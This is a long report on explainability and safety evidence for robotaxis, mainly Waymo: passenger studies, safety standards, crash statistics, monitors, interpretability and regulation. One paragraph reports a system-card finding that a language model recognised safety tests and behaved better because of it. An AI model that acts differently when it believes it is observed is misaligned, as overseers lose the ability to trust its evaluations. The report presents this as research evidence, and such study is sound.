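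How much an agent can read also depends on how often the cars ask for help. If all 3,000 cars were on the road and each made one request an hour that took a minute to resolve, each agent would be busy for about 43 minutes an hour. With two requests per car, each agent would have 86 minutes of work an hour, and some cars would have to wait. None of the seven companies that answered Senator Ed Markey's questions in 2026 disclosed how often its staff intervene.

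All seven companies claimed their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Senator Markey's office says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. If the car cannot reliably reject bad advice, a remote assistant who acts on a wrong explanation could cause harm. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the car and the remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe in combination.

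Waymo's staff have very little ability to move a car themselves. In Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), the company says that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a traffic lane, but have done so only in training.

### What a robotaxi shows its riders

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California regulators, describes on-screen buttons that let riders start the trip, lock the doors, call support or ask the car to pull over. The screen also shows the arrival time, destination details and, if something interrupts the trip, instructions. None of the filing's examples of on-screen information explains an individual manoeuvre such as braking.

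A rider who presses "Pull over" gets a message that the car is looking for a safe place to stop. Support staff typically answer calls within 60 seconds, and a car at 30 mph travels half a mile in that time. These controls let a frightened rider end the journey, but they don't help when the car brakes for three seconds.

Riders can act immediately on one of Waymo's warnings. If a cyclist or another road user is approaching when a rider opens the door, the car gives a visual and audible alert. The alert comes in time for the rider to keep the door closed, which they can do without knowing how the software detected the cyclist.

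Riders can also see what the car detects and the route it is taking (Waymo, 2024). Google Design's *Trusting Driverless Cars* says that this view is deliberately simpler than the car's data. The designers drew people realistically because riders consider them the most important thing for the car to notice.

In July 2026 Waymo added Google's Gemini assistant to its new Ojai vehicle. Riders can use it to change the temperature, ask about a monument or have the car pull over. According to Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026), the assistant works independently of the driving system and has no access to real-time driving data. If a rider asks why the car just braked, the assistant can at best explain how Waymo cars drive in general, and any more specific reason would be a guess, even if it sounded confident.

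### Experiments with passengers

In *What and When to Explain?* (2023), Kim, Yeo and colleagues tested explanations on mixed-reality displays in real vehicles on the road. Passengers saw what the car had detected, what it was paying attention to, or both. The display was on either all the time or only in risky situations. Showing what the car had detected did not explain the causes of its actions, but it improved passengers' ratings of trust, safety and usability, and their awareness of the situation, without adding to their mental workload.

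This result supports screens like Waymo's, but it also shows how easily a display can raise trust without explaining a decision. A passenger cannot tell whether the planner uses what the screen shows, and the same is true of the output of a separate object head.

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, studied how specific a spoken explanation should be. Thirty-nine people each took three simulated rides of about four minutes in a virtual-reality headset. On one ride, the explanations were vague, such as "stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane". On the other two, they were specific enough to reveal any mistake in identifying an object, such as calling a car a van. One of 22 explanations was wrong on one of these rides, and 12 of 24 were wrong on the other. The mistakes never affected the driving.

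| Average response | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Urge to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses when confused, anxious or unsafe | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |

Passengers were clearly more anxious when they heard many errors. Vague explanations made a negligible and statistically insignificant difference to how safe passengers felt (4.89 versus 4.93), although the paper's abstract says they lowered the feeling of safety. The urge to take over differed reliably only between the vague ride and the one with many errors. Nobody could actually take over, so the study measured only the wish to do so.

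The vague wording could hide errors from passengers entirely. A car that misidentified half the objects around it might have seemed as safe as one that made no mistakes. Hiding these errors might be kind to a passenger, who can do little about them, but a supervising driver needs to hear about them because the next mistake might affect the driving.

Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, point out that earlier research relied heavily on surveys and simulators, attracted technology enthusiasts and concentrated on drivers. In their own field studies, which put 144 people in autonomous vehicles in real traffic, they found that breathing, camera and voice measurements were reliable and practical ways to study passengers' emotional state. These measurements could replace some of the questionnaires, but they don't show whether passengers understand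 the car.

### Wrong explanations that people notice

In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024, presented at a 2025 conference), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues tested how wrong explanations affected 232 people. Each participant watched videos of a simulated car in nine situations and saw each situation three times. The car drove identically and correctly each time, but the explanation changed. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, participants might be told correctly that it was braking for a pedestrian, or wrongly that it was braking for a cyclist or merging right because of a cyclist.

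| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Participants lost confidence in the driving even though it had not changed. This was partly reasonable, since a car that mislabels a pedestrian as a cyclist may have a perception problem that will matter later. But if a separate program wrote the explanation, as in the two-network system that Kim and Rohrbach's team built, the mistake might have nothing to do with the driving. People could then distrust a good planner because of a faulty explanation.

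These participants could catch the errors because the pedestrian was visible in the video, and seeing each situation three times made the errors easier to spot. The study is therefore good evidence about wrong explanations that people notice, but it cannot show what happens when an explanation describes the road correctly and gives a reason the planner did not use.

### Trust without warrant

A fluent explanation of that kind is the most dangerous, because nothing on the road contradicts it. Suppose a supervising driver keeps her foot over the brake whenever she thinks the car has at least a 5% chance of missing a pedestrian. At first she puts the chance at 10% on every road. The car then makes 50 stops with the message "stopping for pedestrian". There is a pedestrian each time, so she has no reason to doubt the message. She lowers her estimate to 1% and rests her foot on the floor. But if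 the planner was responding to the crosswalk stripes, the real chance on a road without stripes might be 40%.

Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. In this example, the explanation worsened her calibration by persuading her that the car had an ability it lacked. A display showing only the car's speed would have left her more cautious.

Omeiza and colleagues cite research in which placebo explanations, which carry no real information about the decision, had positive effects similar to those of real ones. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believed the system even when its explanations were wrong. Neither finding seems to come from research on driving. *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), a driving simulator study, found that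 people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it.

None of these studies followed the same drivers from an unfaithful explanation to a failed takeover. Researchers could do this in a simulator by giving one group faithful explanations, another plausible but unfaithful ones, and a third none. After an hour of uneventful driving, the car would meet a situation it handles badly, which drivers could have anticipated from the faithful explanations. Researchers would then compare how many drivers in each group braked in time.

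Explanations do not always raise trust. *Look Who's Talking Now* (2019) notes that earlier studies had mixed results. A driver who finds the car's voice irritating might ignore the reasons it gives, whether they are good or bad.

### A plain statement instead of a reason

Designers could avoid much of this danger by giving passengers no reasons. The screen would show "stopping" and perhaps how long the stop is likely to last. A passenger can't correct the planner, so a reason may only give them something to worry about or a false sense of understanding.

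Kim and Yeo's on-road study gives this proposal some support, since its passengers benefited from a display that gave no causes. In Koo and colleagues' study, the drivers who heard only "Car is braking" drove worst, but this result may not apply to passengers. The suspected harm was that the drivers stopped taking responsibility for steering, which passengers don't have. Omeiza and colleagues' vague explanations did about as well as specific ones with few errors, but they still included a reason, so they were not plain statements.

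In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, comfort averaged 4.59 after a correct explanation and 3.48 after one with a wrong reason. The experiment had no plain statement, such as "braking", for comparison. Assuming one would have scored 4.4, giving reasons would be better on average, even for comfort alone, only if fewer than about 17% of them were noticeably wrong.

Another option is to show people how uncertain the car is. Omeiza and colleagues describe two studies by Kunze and colleagues that tested this with people who had to supervise the automation. In one, an animated heartbeat showing the car's uncertainty helped people calibrate their trust and made them more aware of the situation. In the other, a display at the edge of their vision reduced their workload and helped them take over control from the car more effectively. This evidence is among the most relevant to supervising drivers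 because it covers how well people took over as well as how they felt.

A passenger would gain less from such a display. A passenger who learns that the car is only 60% sure about an object ahead can do nothing except press "Pull over", and the anxiety in Omeiza and colleagues' study suggests many would rather not know. A percentage that is too high also creates unwarranted trust, as a false reason does.

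The message "Stopping" is also much easier to keep faithful than a reason, because the software can show it whenever it sends the command to stop. A passenger who wants to know more could receive the reason after the ride, once engineers have had time to run intervention tests. Robert's finding suggests that a late explanation would do little for trust, but it could still answer the passenger's question. The company would have to choose which events to test, since it could not test every sudden stop in a fleet that gives more than a million rides a month.

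## Opaque decisions and the case for safety

A company can argue that its fleet is safe without knowing why each car braked. It can do so with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a robotaxi injures people in Phoenix less often than human drivers do. Narrower claims support it, for example that the car detects pedestrians at night, and each needs its own evidence. If engineers can't say how the planner reaches its decisions, some of those claims become hard to support.

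### From hazard to test

Car engineers normally link each hazard to a requirement, the requirement to a piece of the design, and the design to a test. For a conventional emergency brake with a radar and a camera, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car brakes hard on an open highway and the car behind hits it |
| Safety goal | No hard braking unless something is in the car's path |
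| Requirement | Brake hard only if radar and camera both report an object in the lane for 0.2 seconds |
| Design | A function that compares the two reports and blocks the command if they disagree |
| Test | Feed in a false radar object with a clear camera image and confirm that the brakes stay off |

If drivers report phantom braking, an engineer can trace the problem back through the code and the requirements. She might find that a programmer typed 0.02 seconds instead of 0.2, or that the requirement was wrong because both sensors can mistake a bridge for a vehicle.

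The safety case for a learned planner still has the hazard, the goal and the test, but not the two steps that connect them. No part of the network is dedicated to confirming that an obstacle is there. Recordings of human driving replace the written requirement, and nobody can list everything a network will learn from them.

Some ordinary checks also become much less informative. Engineers often confirm that their tests have run every line of a program. A neural network performs the same sequence of calculations for every image, so a single image may run every line. And if an engineer corrects one line of conventional code, she can identify the functions that depend on it and retest those. But retraining shifts many weights at once, so any part of the planner's behaviour might change.

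### What four standards require

Four documents guide most of this work, and they deal with different sources of danger.

| Standard | Danger it covers | What the developer has to produce |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2011, revised 2018) | Faults in electronics and software, such as a broken sensor or a coding error | The chain from hazard to test, with more rigorous work for greater risks |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Harm without any fault, because the design cannot cope with a situation or people misuse it in foreseeable ways | An analysis of conditions that could trigger harm, tests of the known ones and a search for unknown ones |
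| UL 4600 (2020, since revised) | Anything that could make an autonomous product unsafe, including poor maintenance | A safety case, an independent assessment and measurements in service that could expose a wrong assumption |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors by trained models in vehicles | Safety requirements for the model, with evidence about its data, its testing and its performance in use |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily people could control it. Ratings range from A to D, with D requiring the strictest methods. But a planner that brakes for a shadow may have no fault under the standard, because the computer is running the network exactly as its developers intended.

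ISO 21448 covers that case and would also cover the Uber software's failure to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The standard's weak point is the search for unknown conditions, because no one can prove that a list of them is complete.

UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving. The developer chooses the safety claims and has to defend them, using the standard's long lists of hazards that people tend to forget. Koopman, who criticised Cruise's account of its crash, led the drafting. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two ISO standards to trained models and lets developers use explanation methods as part of their evidence. None of the four documents requires an explanation of every decision to show that a system is safe.

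### How many miles would be enough

A company could instead count how often the planner fails, without examining how it makes decisions. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving this would take.

Suppose every mile carries the same small chance, F, of a death. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, the fleet has to drive so far without a death that a fleet with rate F would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. With C for the confidence level,

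(1 − F)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F). When F is tiny, ln(1 − F) is almost exactly −F, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / F

In 2013, the death rate for human drivers in the US was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so F, the number of deaths per mile, is 0.0000000109. For 95% confidence, dividing −ln(0.05), or about 3.00, by F gives about 275 million miles.

That is the best case, because it assumes no deaths. With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim, and with two, about 578 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take around 8.8 billion miles if the rate were the same as for human drivers.

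Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, which would take 12.5 years to reach 275 million miles. They concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before selling them. That conclusion still holds, but fleets that already carry passengers are now far larger than 100 cars. Waymo's published totals rose by about 51 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026. At that pace, 275 million miles would take 16 months and 8.8 billion would take 43 years.

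### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes on those miles, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts in the first three rows below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

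| Crashes involving | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Chance alone could not plausibly explain the gap, even with only three serious crashes. If 58 is the right figure for human drivers, the 95% range for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

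The human figures depend on some judgement. Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also adjusts the human rates to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It concedes on its data page that no perfect comparison exists, but in a September 2026 post it calls the data "unequivocal".

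Waymo has not driven enough miles to show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes fatal crashes involving driverless Waymos in San Francisco and Arizona, and later in Dallas. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as 2.3 per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate of 1.09. Leaving out crashes that were not Waymo's fault lowers the limit to 1.1, but that comparison would favour Waymo because the human rate includes people who died through no fault of the driver. The human rate also covers freeways and the whole country.

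### Independent checks and criticism

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. It used crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, when robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contacts, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Across all companies, only 22% of the 736 crashes they kept met or might have met that standard.

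Sixty-four of these crashes involved driverless Waymos, which had covered about 50 million miles. Their rate of 1.3 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the human rate of 4.1. Waymos also rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were rear-ended 40% less often. The lower rate of being rear-ended is some evidence against frequent unexplained braking, which would tend to cause such crashes.

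According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. The San Francisco comparison included human driving in Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's cars kept mostly to the city. If the city's streets are more dangerous than those in the surrounding areas, the study understated Waymo's advantage there.

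Teoh and colleagues also found that 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Part of the reduction in injury crashes therefore comes from having fewer people at risk, but this doesn't explain the fall in injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. The study is also not entirely independent of Waymo, which supplied the mileage and lists IIHS among its safety research partners.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Waymo's figures also leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If nothing touched the Waymo, that crash would not count. Police data leave out untouched human-driven cars too, so the same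 rule applies to both, but it could hide harm caused by a car that brakes or stops unexpectedly.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) argues that the question is still open and that cities have better ways to prevent deaths. Zipper has a good case on deaths, but the evidence now favours Waymo on injuries on the city streets where it operates. A report by Impact NYC claims that Waymo has a higher rate of serious and fatal crashes than New York's taxis and other hired cars. Miller (2026), who writes a transport newsletter, says the claim is wrong. There are so few serious crashes that including or excluding one can change the result considerably.

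This evidence doesn't apply to other companies. The US requires them to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles in enough detail to calculate a rate. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) says the industry has no common yardstick for its safety claims. Crash counts are misleading without mileage. The Los Angeles Times found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, but its mileage there rose much faster, from 5 million miles in 2024 to about 47 million over the next 15 months.

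### What a good crash record leaves open

An average can hide a serious weakness in a rare situation. Suppose a particular roadworks layout appears once every 20 million miles, and the planner causes an injury crash in half of the encounters. In 271 million miles, Waymo's cars would meet it about 14 times and cause about seven injury crashes. Those seven would be easy to miss among 183 injury crashes unless somebody noticed what they had in common.

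Waymo's cars have illegally passed stopped school buses, a weakness that crash rates did not show. US drivers must stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* describes violations by Waymos in Atlanta starting in September 2025, a software fix in November, a recall in December, and another incident on 12 January 2026. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that the Austin school district listed at least five violations after Waymo said it had fixed the software. One car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road.

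A violation that causes no collision does not raise an injury rate. The NTSB still opened an investigation, and Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* defends the decision to examine dangerous events before somebody dies.

New cities raise a similar problem. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't operated yet. The five areas in Waymo's comparison get no significant snow, according to an earlier version of Waymo's data page, so the record doesn't measure how safely its cars drive in snow. Waymo is preparing driverless service in Denver, where it snows, and plans to expand to London and Singapore, where people drive on the left.

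Software updates weaken the statistics further, because the formula assumes that the chance of a death stays the same from mile to mile. Waymo's 271 million miles come from many versions of its software. If a new version had driven 20 million miles without a death, then at 95% confidence those miles alone would show only that its death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate. Earlier miles still provide some evidence if the change was small. With a retrained network, the company needs evidence that a small change to the software was also a small change in behaviour.

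### Backups and monitors that need no explanation

Developers can also limit what an opaque planner can do by adding a simple program that checks the car's situation and overrides the planner when the car gets too close to something. Engineers can trace this program from hazard to test in the conventional way, even if they cannot trace the planner.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed rules of this kind in 2017, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Their minimum distance to the vehicle ahead is

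d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle ahead and ρ is the time the car takes to respond. The car may accelerate at up to a during that time, then brakes at b or harder. The vehicle ahead might brake as hard as B. Suppose both travel at 30 metres per second, about 67 mph, with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b = 6 and B = 8 metres per second squared. The four terms are then 15, 0.25, 80.1 and 56.3 metres, and the minimum distance is about 39 metres. If the gap is smaller, the program restricts the planner and makes the car brake.

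The rule works only if the program has the other vehicle's correct position. If the planner and its backup rely on the same object list, neither will respond to a pedestrian missing from it. Suppose a planner makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and its backup misses 1% of these errors. If the failures are independent, a dangerous error gets through once in a million hours. But if half the planner's errors come from a perception fault that also makes the backup miss them, one gets through about every 20,000 hours. A backup with its own sensors reduces this danger, though darkness or heavy rain may affect both sets.

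The backup also protects only against hazards that its designers specified. A rule about following distance does not make a car wait for a school bus. Braking is not always the safe response, and the Cruise car's pull-over was itself meant to be safe. A sensitive backup can also cause phantom braking, and Uber delayed its emergency braking for fear of false alarms.

Other monitors detect unfamiliar conditions. The software can compare the network's activations with those recorded during training, then slow the car or call remote staff when they differ too much. This may detect a snowstorm if the car was trained in Phoenix. It would probably miss the planner's wrong response to a pedestrian on an ordinary road without crosswalk stripes, because each part of that scene is familiar.

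A backup can also hide the planner's faults from people who judge the planner by how the vehicle drives, as it did in CW-Net's cyclist test. A developer should therefore count how often the backup intervenes and investigate those interventions, even if none ends in a crash.

### What interpretability could add to a safety case

Interpretability could help most where a planner does the right thing for the wrong reason. If engineers find that a car stops for crosswalk stripes rather than pedestrians, they know that its good test results at crosswalks are not evidence that it stops for pedestrians.

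They also know what to test next. A team testing Motzkus and Bernhard's planner, whose traffic-light score partly depended on features for a car ahead, would run it at red lights on empty roads. Random test driving might take a long time to produce enough of these cases, because other cars are usually nearby.

A third use is checking a repair. According to Waymo's recall notice, the company's cars could yield to a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Suppose the planner had been using a gap in traffic as its signal to go. Training on more school-bus recordings might make it wait longer but still rely on that signal. Engineers could edit the lights and the stop arm out of recorded scenes one at a time, then change the surrounding traffic, and see which edits made the repaired planner move. If the traffic still determined when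 it moved, they would have reason to expect more violations.

There is little evidence that interpretability has improved a real safety case. CW-Net revealed that a planner did not account for cyclists, but the planner was experimental and was running on a closed course. The finding that another planner ignored its rear camera came from recorded data. Waymo has published its acceptance criteria for new software, but its public evidence of safety is mainly its crash record, not an account of what happens inside its networks.

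The nearest example from a released product concerns a language model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes safety tests in which the model sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal patterns linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more, so its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognizing the tests. Anthropic considered this in its pre-release assessment, but the finding does not establish that the model became safer as a result.

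A safety case also has to give more weight to finding a defect than to finding none. If engineers use an intervention test to show that a planner stops for stripes, they have found a defect, but they learn much less from searching for such shortcuts and finding none. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the planner has a dangerous shortcut, and the method finds 40% of those that exist. If the method finds nothing, the chance falls only to 13%.

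### Whether a safe system has to be explainable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks developers should avoid using opaque models for serious decisions where possible. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate. She cites a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences that predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial scoring system used in US courts.

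That example uses a table of facts that already have names. The case for interpretable models is much harder to make for camera images, which consist of millions of pixels that mean nothing individually. Image networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples give Rudin some support, as does CW-Net's small loss of driving performance. But CW-Net's concept scores were often wrong and its encoder remained opaque. Her proposal would be more convincing for cars if an interpretable planner drove as well as its rivals and passed intervention tests on its named parts.

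Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, takes nearly the opposite view in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also harmed patients with treatments based on convincing but false theories. London concludes that careful tests of a system's accuracy matter more than an explanation of how it works. His argument is strong when applied to robotaxis. If a fleet causes 82% fewer injury crashes, keeping it off the road until somebody can explain how it works would lead to more injuries.

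Unlike aspirin, however, a planner changes with every update and is used on new roads. London's best answer is that developers should test each system for its intended use and should not extend that use without new tests. That answer is good enough for common situations, but it helps less with situations too rare to test in large numbers, where knowing what the planner responds to might be the only early warning.

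John Zerilli and colleagues ask in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) why people expect more of machines than of each other. Drivers are licensed without any examination of their brains, and they do not reliably know their own reasons. In an experiment Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None named position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. A driver who says "I braked because of the truck" may likewise be offering a plausible guess. Zerilli and colleagues think machines should give the sort of reasons people give each other, rather than a full account of their internal workings.

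People don't judge drivers only by the reasons drivers give, so the comparison is only partly fair. They also know that somebody who stops for a pedestrian on a crosswalk will recognize one elsewhere, because human drivers see and understand people in broadly similar ways. A planner that relies on the crosswalk's stripes may not stop for a pedestrian elsewhere. A fault in Waymo's software could also affect about 3,000 cars, rather than the one car affected by a driver's blind spot. Engineers can also change a network's activations and rerun the same moment, which no court can do with a driver.

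Zerilli and colleagues could reply that all this justifies harder tests for machines rather than more explanations for the public. That seems right for passengers, but engineers and investigators have a stronger claim to explanations because they can use them to choose tests and repair faults.

### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly demanded evidence of safety rather than explanations of decisions. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two vehicle agreements. One agreement leads to government approval of vehicle types, while the other also suits countries such as the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

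Both texts require a manufacturer to have a safety management system, an organised way of finding and controlling risks throughout a vehicle's life. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, the manufacturer must also test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, write a safety case, and monitor and report on the vehicles after launch. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the US law firm Sidley, notes that the draft set no single performance score that every system had to reach.

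This allows interpretability as evidence but does not require it. The summary lists no duty to explain individual manoeuvres. A manufacturer could fill a safety case with crash rates and simulations and say little about what led to the planner's decisions, so much will depend on how closely authorities examine these cases. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement by the international motoring federation FIA, calls the rules a beginning rather than "the definitive validation" of the technology.

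The EU AI Act sets duties on logging, human oversight and transparency for high-risk AI, but most do not apply directly to cars. The Act leaves vehicles to the EU's existing approval laws and requires the European Commission to take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. The Act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, so a passenger cannot use it to find out why a robotaxi braked.

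Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard differs from Waymo's comparison with the average driver because it excludes the drunk and distracted people who raise the average crash rate. The Act makes it an offence for an authorised company to give false safety information or withhold it, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, but it does not require the car to output reasons for its decisions.

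In the US, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not the decisions of the software that plans the driving. NHTSA can demand information and seek a recall if it finds a defect. Under its standing order, companies must report individual crashes, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. States add their own rules, such as California's permit and data requirements.

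Aviation regulators have done the most work on explanation. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning that separates the explanations pilots and other users need during operation from those that developers, certifiers and investigators need before and afterwards. Applicants must identify who needs an explanation and why. Explanations for users should be clear, suitably detailed, and available when the user can act on them. The guidance also covers checking that explanations are valid and recording data for later analysis. But it applies only to AI that assists people or works alongside them, so it sets no objectives for an aircraft that makes its decisions without a person in charge, as a robotaxi does.
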